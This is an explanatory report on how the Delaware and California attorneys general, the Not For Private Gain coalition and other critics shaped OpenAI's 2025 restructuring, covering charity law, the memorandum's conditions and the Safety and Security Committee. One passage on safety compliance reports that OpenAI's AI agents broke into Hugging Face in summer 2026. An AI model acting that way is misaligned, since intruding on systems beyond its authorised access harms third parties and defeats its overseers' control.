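# State attorneys general, the Not For Private Gain coalition and the oversight of OpenAI's leaders

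## OpenAI's charity and the states' power to supervise it

A charitable nonprofit corporation, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025. Its charitable purpose, or mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the United States, each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces charity law on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general supervises the Foundation because its founders incorporated it there, and California's does because it operates and holds assets there.

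OpenAI's restructuring has tested whether charity law can hold the leaders of an AI company to account. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the Foundation's control of the business. A coalition of former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked the two attorneys general in April 2025 to stop it, and in October 2025 both let a revised plan go ahead on conditions. The attorneys general drew their bargaining power from long-standing rules about what a charity's directors owe and who can sue them.

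### From research lab to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and ran it as a research lab in California, with no products or revenue. OpenAI (2024) says that donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and that cloud companies added computing credits and discounts. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI said in early filings that it had no plans to develop commercial products and promised to make its research freely available.

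The most important text for a charity's directors is the purpose in its articles of incorporation. The coalition's open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), quotes OpenAI's purpose as amended in April 2020: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not "the private gain of any person". OpenAI adopted that wording some years after it was founded. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, found an earlier purpose in OpenAI's registration with California, which was to do research that advances digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI describes the change as a rephrasing, made in 2019, that serves the same goal, but it is a fairly consequential one. The older text describes a way of working that would plainly be hard to maintain while running a commercial business, whereas the newer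 text describes an outcome, and a board can defend many commercial steps as means to it.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had estimated that building AGI would take something like $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the Foundation kept control. The announcement by OpenAI contained the main terms:

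- OpenAI capped what each investor could earn. For the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the Foundation.
- Only a minority of the Foundation's directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary at one time.
- Where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, only directors without such stakes could vote.

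Investors and employees also signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their returns. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion. With returns capped at 100 times their investment, the first-round investors alone could collect more than $10 billion before the Foundation received any excess from their stakes. The cap would therefore matter only if the business succeeded on an enormous scale, which OpenAI's leaders said was the case they had in mind.

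The structure later gained more layers. A chart in the law review article *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) shows the Foundation wholly owning a company called OpenAI GP LLC. That company controls the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC, whose majority owner is a holding company for the Foundation, employees and investors. The Foundation's board sat at the top of the structure. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that each of its directors had to act to further the mission, and that the principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

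### What the directors of a charity owe

Altman was describing a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else's interest or for a set purpose. People often call the rules that bind a charity's leaders to its purpose "charitable-trust law", even when the charity is a corporation. The difference between a trust and a corporation matters in Delaware, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991).

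The case concerned a family charity run by Fred Kirby. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children its voting members, and two years later they voted his three siblings off the board. Kirby also chaired Alleghany, a company whose stock made up 80% of the charity's assets. In 1985 the charity swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Every director who approved the swap personally held Alleghany stock. Delaware's attorney general joined the siblings' lawsuit and argued that the swap was unfair to the charity.

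The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely forbids trustees from dealing with the trust for personal benefit. The court refused, reasoning that someone who endows a corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. Those rules allow directors to have a personal interest in a transaction if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. Courts also won't second-guess the wisdom of a decision that is valid on its face. This protects OpenAI's directors too, so a judge wouldn't overrule them merely because the judge thought they had released a model too early.

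The directors of a charity, unlike those of a business, have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. The court added in a footnote that approval by disinterested directors would not make such a transaction binding, but would shift the burden of proof to the attorney general. This argument is stronger against a charity with a narrow purpose than against one that may do good in general, so the precise wording of OpenAI's articles matters a great deal.

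Shareholders can sue the directors of a business, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many or too vague to identify. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general therefore represents the beneficiaries in enforcing the directors' duties. The Delaware Supreme Court described this role as both a power and a duty, and said that an attorney general who fails to challenge a self-interested transaction effectively ratifies it for the beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general had objected that the public would then depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that Delaware law still places the burden on that official.

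The attorney general lost. The court found that the charity had received market price for stock it had to sell, when every other buyer would have demanded a discount, and that Kirby's secretive takeover had not harmed the charity financially. The leading statement of the special duty therefore comes from a case in which the court found no breach that it would remedy. *Oberly* doesn't settle how serious a threat to a charity's purpose must be to warrant a remedy when the charity has lost no money.

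### California's reach, and who else can sue

California supervises charities under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. Under *Government Code section 12581*, the Act applies to charitable corporations and others that hold property for charitable purposes. Charitable corporations, as defined in *Government Code § 12582.1*, include similar "foreign" corporations, meaning those from outside California, that do business or hold property in the state for such purposes. OpenAI fits that description, and a copy of its registration form is in OpenAI (2017).

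Under *Government Code Section 12598* (2024), the attorney general has primary responsibility for ensuring that charities comply with their articles and for protecting their assets. The same section partly addresses the concern about budgets that Delaware's attorney general had raised. In an enforcement action, the California office can recover its reasonable legal fees and the cost of its experts, and a court can make individual defendants pay part of them. But the office has limited attention to give each charity, because it supervises well over 100,000 organisations (California Attorney General, 2022).

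It is not entirely clear which state's law applies to a dispute about OpenAI. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation, in this case Delaware, normally governs the duties of a corporation's directors. California's attorney general accepted this in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the directors' duties to the mission and the public follow Delaware law. But OpenAI hasn't agreed how far California's own authority extends. When its lawyers answered a petition to the attorney general's office in May 2025, they expressly set aside the scope of the office's powers and the choice between the two states' laws (OpenAI, 2025).

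The attorney general is one of several parties who can sue over a breach of charitable trust in California. *Corporations Code § 5142* also allows suits by the corporation itself or a member acting in its name, an officer, a director, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and a "relator", who is a private person with the attorney general's permission to sue. Being a donor or a member of the public is not enough on its own.

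California's courts have protected dissenting directors in particular. In 1964 the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue after the attorney general declined to act. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued four fellow directors in 2017 over a settlement with the founder's disinherited son. Six months later they left her off the board, then argued that she could not continue the suit because she was no longer a director. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), partly because directors accused of wrongdoing could otherwise end a case by removing whoever brought it. The court also repeated that the attorney general alone cannot provide all the enforcement charity law needs.

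These provisions are in California's code for its own "nonprofit public benefit corporations", which are charities, unlike the for-profit public benefit corporations discussed below. A director of a Delaware charity such as OpenAI's might not be able to rely on them. Delaware lets ousted directors ask a court for review, as the Kirby siblings did, but the court considers only harm to the charity and its beneficiaries, or personal gain by the person in control.

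Outsiders have a harder time. Musk was already suing OpenAI in federal court when he and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied to California's attorney general for relator status. Although Musk was a founder and major donor, the attorney general refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025. OpenAI filed the decision in court the next day with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

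### What a court can order

Section 5142 allows a court to block a breach in advance, correct it or award damages. But the court can undo a contract only if every party to it is in the case, the result is equitable, and no party has already paid in good faith without notice of the restriction on the charity's assets. Because OpenAI raises billions from investors, an attorney general is much better placed to act before a deal closes than afterwards.

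A California court may also remove a director of one of the state's charities for dishonest acts, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and may bar that person from re-election for a time. The Delaware Supreme Court regards shareholders as the proper judges of who should serve as a director of a business, but it wrote that for a charity, courts have "the power and the duty to remove a faithless fiduciary". Removal is the remedy that comes closest to holding a leader personally to account, but it applies to people as fiduciaries of the charity. If an executive runs only the subsidiary, the charity's board has to discipline that person, and the attorney general has to press the board to do so.

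The remaining sanctions are either very small or very large. A violation of California's supervision statute with intent to deceive carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000 under *Government Code § 12591.1*, a negligible amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The attorney general can also suspend or revoke a charity's registration. The most severe sanction is dissolution, which Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to consider for OpenAI in January 2024.

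### The public benefit corporation and the plan of December 2024

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation states a public benefit. In terms of enforcement, it is much closer to a business than to a charity.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. A charity's directors don't have to strike this balance, because investors' returns matter to them only as a means to the charity's purpose. A PBC's directors also owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. The test for their balancing decisions is lenient, since a decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that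 "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Only stockholders with enough stock can sue over the balance, so an attorney general who owns no shares cannot. Section 367 sets the threshold at 2% of the outstanding shares or, for a listed company, at shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $300 billion valuation that the coalition cited in April 2025, 2% of OpenAI would have been worth $6 billion. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it must publish the report only if its certificate or bylaws require it.

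On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published its board's plan to move the business into this form. A Delaware PBC with ordinary shares would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" and would have the mission as its stated public benefit. The Foundation would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The main reason OpenAI gave was that it needed more capital than it had ever imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would survive without a controlling role.

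The two attorneys general would have kept their authority over the Foundation, including over whether it got a fair price and how it spent its money. Decisions about building and releasing AI systems would have moved to directors with no enforceable duty to the public. The attorneys general might still have had an indirect route, because the Foundation, as a large stockholder, could have sued over how those directors balanced competing interests, and an attorney general could have pressed the Foundation's directors to do so. That would be a slow way to contest the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that a conversion was coming and eleven weeks before OpenAI published the plan.

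## The case against the restructuring and OpenAI's answers

By April 2025 Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for six months. On 17 April the coalition sent her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, an open letter making a legal case for stopping the plans. NBC DFW reported that the coalition delivered a copy to OpenAI's board the following Tuesday, the evening before publishing it.

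Ten people who had worked at OpenAI signed Not for Private Gain. One of them, Page Hedley, who was there in 2017 and 2018, organised the letter with people from two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Eight of the other nine had left OpenAI in 2023 or 2024. Three Nobel laureates also signed: the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. So did several legal scholars, including Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA, who has written a book on public benefit corporations. The signers accepted that a business could in principle build AGI responsibly, but argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and had benefited from doing so.

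### The mission and the six safeguards

The signers argued from the wording of OpenAI's articles that building AGI is only a means to the organisation's purpose. They quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well. OpenAI's Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. That promise makes little sense for an organisation whose purpose is to build AGI.

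OpenAI doesn't dispute the wording, but it treats the means as nearly indispensable. The same Charter commits it to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Much of the later argument is about how far this reasoning extends, because if OpenAI can fulfil its mission only at the cutting edge, nearly anything that keeps it there can count as serving the mission.

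The signers then compared six safeguards in the existing structure with the December 2024 plan. The plan would clearly end two of them, the rule that profit comes second to the mission and the leaders' duty to advance the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. The Foundation's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI builds would end by default, because the technology would presumably belong to the PBC. Press reports suggested that investors had made their funding conditional on removing the cap on their profits. OpenAI hadn't said whether it would keep the last two, a board with an independent majority and the promise to stop and assist. In May 2023, Altman had told Congress that OpenAI stayed focused on its mission because of most of these same safeguards, and the signers wanted to know what had changed by September 2024.

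Only two of the six were therefore certain losses. The rest of the comparison relied on default rules, press reports or OpenAI's silence, partly because OpenAI had published so little detail. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman (2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that any changes would strengthen the nonprofit, and that the new PBC would resemble those of xAI, Musk's AI company, and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The coalition later pointed out that none of its signers from OpenAI worked at Anthropic. Comparing the new PBC to xAI and Anthropic also did not answer the coalition's objection, because neither company began as a charity, so neither had a duty to the public to give up.

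### Whether money could replace control

OpenAI's main offer to the public was a much richer charity. In December 2024 it promised "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", with many times what its donors had given. The signers replied that this wealth wouldn't be new, because the Foundation would be exchanging a stake it already held for shares. They also said OpenAI had put no value on the control the Foundation would lose in the same transaction.

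They also argued that no price could be high enough, because a charity that sold this much influence over AGI could not buy it back. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit whose mission was to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a business in 1943 so that it could pursue other charitable work.

The signers' point is that the money is useful but arrives when control matters most. Their comparison is somewhat too strong, because OpenAI is one of several companies at the frontier, as they stressed elsewhere in the letter, and control of one such company is worth less than control of the only project. A charity with tens of billions of dollars and no business to protect could fund safety research or campaign for regulation, which would arguably do more for the mission. But the charitable work that OpenAI had proposed was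 in fields such as health care and education, not AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, had a related worry that a well-funded nonprofit on the side might give the PBC too much leeway to become a "normal company".

### Capital and competition

OpenAI explained its need for capital most fully in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter of 15 May that answered a separate petition to Bonta. The company's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, had required more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent rounds because it couldn't offer them conventional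 equity, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change its structure. If OpenAI fell behind, the lawyers argued, AGI would end up with a few companies that had no charitable mission.

The coalition had already addressed most of this in April. It accepted that competitive advantage might be relevant but said it was not a sufficient reason to restructure, because OpenAI had chosen its structure knowing it would make it harder to compete. The claim that humanity gains if OpenAI wins also assumes that OpenAI is better than its rivals. The signers doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety. In their view, the most significant difference between OpenAI and its competitors was OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove.

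OpenAI had also argued that American companies needed to stay ahead of China. The signers answered that OpenAI could in that case offer its computing power and staff to another American company. I think this is one of their less convincing points, because a board could reasonably doubt that any rival was trustworthy enough. Courts give directors latitude, so an informed and disinterested board might well have defended the competitive argument successfully.

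The signers' argument was stronger when they treated the profit cap and nonprofit control as separate issues. Investors' dislike of capped profit interests is a reason to give them ordinary shares, but not obviously a reason to end the Foundation's control, and the signers noted that OpenAI had never explained the connection.

Investors' later behavior supports the coalition on this point. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, and OpenAI had to restructure by the end of the year to secure all of it. In May OpenAI announced that the Foundation would keep control after all. The Decoder (2025) reported that key investors seemed to find this acceptable and that, according to Altman, SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) also contrasted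 the lawyers' account of reluctant investors with an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can fill up after many investors have declined. But if OpenAI was offered more money than it sought, its structure probably wasn't leaving it short of capital, at least at that point.

### What the coalition asked for

The signers gave the attorneys general thirteen questions for OpenAI to answer, including who would have recourse if the PBC did something clearly harmful to humanity. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and preserve all six safeguards, but recognised that this would not be enough, because those safeguards had not kept management from trying to remove them.

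They therefore asked for changes to the board. They wanted a majority of directors to have no direct or indirect interest in the business, and they wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, prompt answers from management and enough expertise to notice when the business departs from the mission. The attorneys general, or an independent body they appointed, would oversee the changes. The signers also asked for the removal of any director "found to have undermined the integrity of the board's decision" on the restructuring. This request came closest to holding individuals to account, but it depended on the findings of an investigation, and the signers accused no director by name.

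### Critics who wanted the assets moved

The coalition wanted the Foundation to keep control of OpenAI and become better at using it. Other critics had given up on the Foundation.

On 9 April, more than 50 leaders of nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, most of them Californian, asked Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring and move all of the Foundation's charitable assets to independent charities. OpenAI's lawyers answered their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) on 15 May. The petitioners' model was what California's regulators did in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit businesses and the regulators had the value of their charitable assets put into new foundations. They wanted the valuation of OpenAI's charitable assets to include the right to control the company and to be at least $97.4 billion, the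 amount that Musk and other investors had bid for the assets in February.

Their main evidence that the Foundation could no longer protect its assets was what happened in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. Blackwell and colleagues attributed this to people with a financial interest in the business. OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the idea that employees had acted for money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter disagreed, telling Lovely that employees were about to sell shares at the time and some had millions of dollars at stake. That is one anonymous account, but the timing of the share sale makes it plausible that money was at least part of the motive.

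OpenAI had better answers on the law. Its lawyers argued that the health cases relied on a California statute specific to health facilities, and that an independent valuation had supported the Foundation's transfer of assets to the business in 2019. They also dismissed Musk's bid as a sham, and a rival's hostile offer is an odd basis for a minimum price. But by September OpenAI was proposing a stake of about $100 billion for the Foundation, so the amount Musk offered wasn't outlandish. The lawyers' complaint that the petitioners had misdescribed the plan was weaker. The petitioners had written that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work, which was accurate on 9 April, almost four weeks before OpenAI changed the plan.

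The lawyers also said that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of competitors, especially Musk. In response, the Not For Private Gain coalition told Lovely that none of its signers worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors.

Public Citizen went further than the petitioners by calling for the Foundation to be dissolved. It had argued since January 2024 that Altman's dismissal and return showed that the nonprofit was the "subordinate partner". Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025, repeated that call and asked that the Foundation's assets, including its controlling interest, go to independent charities. If the attorneys general would not do that, Public Citizen wanted them at least to direct the Foundation's new $100 billion stake to such charities. Otherwise, it warned, the Foundation would promote the company's interests as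 a corporate foundation, while its control shielded the company from ordinary shareholders.

Public Citizen also doubted that $100 billion was enough to compensate for the end of the profit cap. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in less than two years, and the group argued that the Foundation should receive at least the part of OpenAI's value that came from lifting the cap. The principle is sensible, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth with the cap, and much of the increase surely came from ChatGPT's growth.

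The critics disagree mainly about whether the Foundation's board could ever act against the business. If it could, moving the assets elsewhere would give up the public's best means of influencing how OpenAI builds AGI, but if not, the coalition was defending control that was mainly formal. The coalition made requests about the board's staff, information and independence, in effect hoping that a better-equipped board would behave differently.

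### The change of plan in May 2025

For her review, Jennings hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. She also coordinated with Bonta, whose office had opened its own investigation. The Delaware Department of Justice later said that from the start she had aimed to put the safety mission before the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control of the PBC, and secure fair treatment for the nonprofit, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

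On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the Foundation would keep control of the business, which would still become a PBC. The Foundation would also be a large shareholder. Fortune (2025) described this as a reversal. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said that the board had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general, and Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The coalition's contribution is hard to judge. Its letter had been public for less than two weeks, whereas Delaware's review had run for almost seven months. The attorneys general's objections probably mattered most because they could threaten to go to court, but the letter gave them a detailed legal argument and made it harder to approve the old plan quietly.

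The same announcement confirmed the end of the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the cap would rarely take effect, and investors would have little to gain from its removal. They would gain much only if enormous profits remain possible, in which case the Foundation was giving up something valuable.

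Later in May, Hedley, Dorff and three others sent the attorneys general a follow-up. They called the new plan a possible step in the right direction, but OpenAI had not explained what "control" meant, so they assessed what Delaware law would provide by default. In the May letter, Not for Private Gain identified three gaps:

- **Duties.** The existing business's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. PBC directors whom the Foundation elected would have the same duty to balance the two as any others, and so would their replacements if the Foundation dismissed them.
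- **Powers.** The Foundation managed the existing business, whereas a controlling shareholder can elect directors, and sometimes remove them, but doesn't run the company.
- **Enforcement.** Any power that the Foundation's board lost would also be beyond the attorneys general's reach. Large shareholders could still sue over the PBC's public benefit, but the signers knew of no reported case in which any had enforced one.

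They proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation state a primary duty to the mission and the Charter, above shareholders' interests. They also wanted the Foundation to have at least the powers it held under the operating agreement, including the power to fire executives. Failing that, they wanted OpenAI to set up another enforcement regime as independent and robust as that of the attorneys general.

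OpenAI's lawyers closed part of the second gap in their letter of 15 May. The Foundation alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. On the first gap, the lawyers only restated the balancing duty. Lovely reported that SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from the firm's perspective. If so, either nonprofit control had never much hindered fundraising, or investors expected the new version to constrain them very little. Either reading could support the coalition's case. The question of duties stayed open through the summer, and the coalition judged that November that the attorneys general's final terms had only partly addressed it.

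### The warning on child safety

Bonta and Jennings broadened their review of OpenAI's structure to include its product. After meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, they wrote to its board on 5 September about the suicide of a young Californian who had prolonged conversations with ChatGPT, and about a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The Californian's parents had sued OpenAI and Altman in August.

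Forty-four attorneys general had already warned AI companies about chatbots and children that summer. Bonta and Jennings could also invoke OpenAI's charitable mission. They told the board that the mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce it. The law firm Kelley Drye noted in *Too Much Chatter* that they also reminded the board its recapitalization was "subject to review". In an ordinary consumer-protection case, they would have had to show that a product broke the law, but here they could raise safety concerns while OpenAI was waiting for a decision it badly needed.

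OpenAI responded with parental controls and work on software to estimate users' ages. On 23 September Bonta said he was "encouraged" after speaking with Altman, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Insurance Journal's fuller version of the story, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), adds that Bonta thought OpenAI had an incentive beyond its users' safety, because he and Jennings had not yet decided on the restructuring.

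## The terms the attorneys general set and how OpenAI has kept them

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office. The next day Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Bonta said the concessions would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, make safety a priority and keep OpenAI in California (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, Jennings argued that OpenAI could remain "a global innovator and one of the world's largest nonprofits" with stronger guardrails on its technology.

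A lawsuit might have preserved the old structure, but courts give directors a lot of latitude, and a loss could have left the attorneys general with no conditions. However, not all of the concessions protect the charity's purpose. The first condition in the memorandum, after a preamble about jobs and tax revenue, is that OpenAI stay in California, which has little to do with that purpose.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), the Not For Private Gain coalition counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

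Under paragraph 22 of the memorandum, Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts and on the deal being financially fair to the Foundation. EyesOnOpenAI, an alliance of more than 60 Californian civic groups, argued in May 2026 that evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts. In *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), the alliance asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and a review of its governance. If the alliance is right, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer binds him, but undoing the transaction would be much harder now that investors have paid for their shares.

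### Control through Class N stock

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as the Foundation holds the special shares called Class N stock. Paragraph 7 requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval for certain other steps, including changing the mission, selling the business or its material assets, issuing more Class N stock and, with some exceptions, creating other shares that carry votes on directors.

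The coalition called this a significant downgrade from the 2019 structure, in which the Foundation managed the business. It also found a weakness in the company's certificate of incorporation, which lets other shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. They might use this power against directors who put the mission first. The risk looks modest for now. The Foundation started with about 26% of the shares, so the others would need roughly nine-tenths of the rest to reach two-thirds, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

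In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI compliant on this condition because the Foundation still held its Class N stock and its powers over the board. Others own 74% of the equity, which Fortune (2026) had earlier described as the Foundation having "ceded 74% control", but the power to appoint directors does not depend on equity.

OpenAI's planned stock market listing, which its finance chief told staff would come in 2027 or sooner, will be a harder test. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will continue after the listing. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two members of EyesOnOpenAI, called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of listed companies, to get involved.

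### Safety decisions and the wording of the mission

On most matters, the company's directors follow the ordinary rule for PBCs and balance the mission against shareholders' returns. Paragraph 8 makes an exception for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", on which the directors may consider only the mission. The company had to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation. This rule partly closes the gap in directors' duties that the coalition identified in May 2025.

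The coalition considers this the most important concession, but in September 2026 it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant". It cited security incidents from that summer, above all one in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents are fairly weak evidence of a breach, because Paragraph 8 governs what directors may consider, and their carelessness could lead to a serious failure even if they never weighed safety against profit. An outsider would need the board's records to tell which had happened, and OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security".

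Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish OpenAI's Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, including its promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so in the coalition's view it doesn't legally bind the company.

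The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the deal's first year published in October 2026, also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. It says OpenAI "quietly dropped" explicit references to safety as part of the restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI seems to have written the report card, which presents a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own and quotes words from it that nearly match EyesOnOpenAI's summary of the letter it sent him that month.

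OpenAI did change its description of its mission, but it did so in its tax returns. American charities briefly describe their mission on an annual return called Form 990, and Fortune counted six changes to OpenAI's description over nine returns. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version cut the description from several sentences to one, which doesn't mention safety.

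The Foundation's certificate of incorporation (Delaware's name for the articles) states the purpose that binds the directors. The coalition had quoted that purpose as amended in 2020, and its wording is nearly the same as the shortened tax description. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum kept the purpose unchanged and gave the company the same mission. The Delaware Department of Justice also described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The new tax wording may show how OpenAI prefers to present itself, but it didn't change the directors' legal duties.

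### The Safety and Security Committee

Paragraphs 9 to 11 keep the Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation's board. The company had to sign a contract that in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures or halt a release even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

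A September 2024 resolution of the Foundation's board defines the committee's powers, but OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. The coalition therefore concluded in November 2025 that the powers seemed broad but poorly defined. It also thought a few part-time directors could not realistically oversee thousands of employees, and recommended that the Foundation give the directors full-time staff and outside experts.

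Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said it had met no pushback. This is probably the best public evidence that any of the safety conditions works in practice, although he did not say which risks worried the committee or how long the delays lasted.

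Less encouragingly, as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company carries out research and "ensures safety", whereas the Foundation makes grants. He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role, but his description oddly leaves out its committee's power to halt a release.

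The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" the committee, but no paragraph of the memorandum does. The closest is paragraph 13, which requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation therefore has a strong right to demand help for the committee but no explicit duty to do so. If its board never asked, the company may not have broken any promise, and an attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their general duty of care.

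Suppose OpenAI has a new model that would bring in billions of dollars. Its test results fall within the company's risk thresholds, but the committee suspects that the tests missed a danger.

- Under the 2019 structure, the Foundation's board managed the business and had to put the mission ahead of profit. It could block the release, and an attorney general could challenge its directors if they let the release go ahead for the sake of revenue.
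- Under the December 2024 plan, the company's directors would have weighed the danger against shareholders' returns. The Foundation would have had no say beyond that of a minority shareholder, and a court would have been unlikely to overturn an informed decision to release a model that had passed its tests.
- Under the 2025 terms, the committee can halt the release despite the passed tests, and its members may not take the lost revenue into account. If they approved the release for commercial reasons, an attorney general could act against them as directors of the charity.

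The 2025 terms come quite close to the 2019 structure in this case, if the committee notices the danger and is willing to act. It would be hard to prove that the committee had acted for the wrong reasons, so the coalition asked the attorneys general to require written records of its important safety decisions at the time it makes them.

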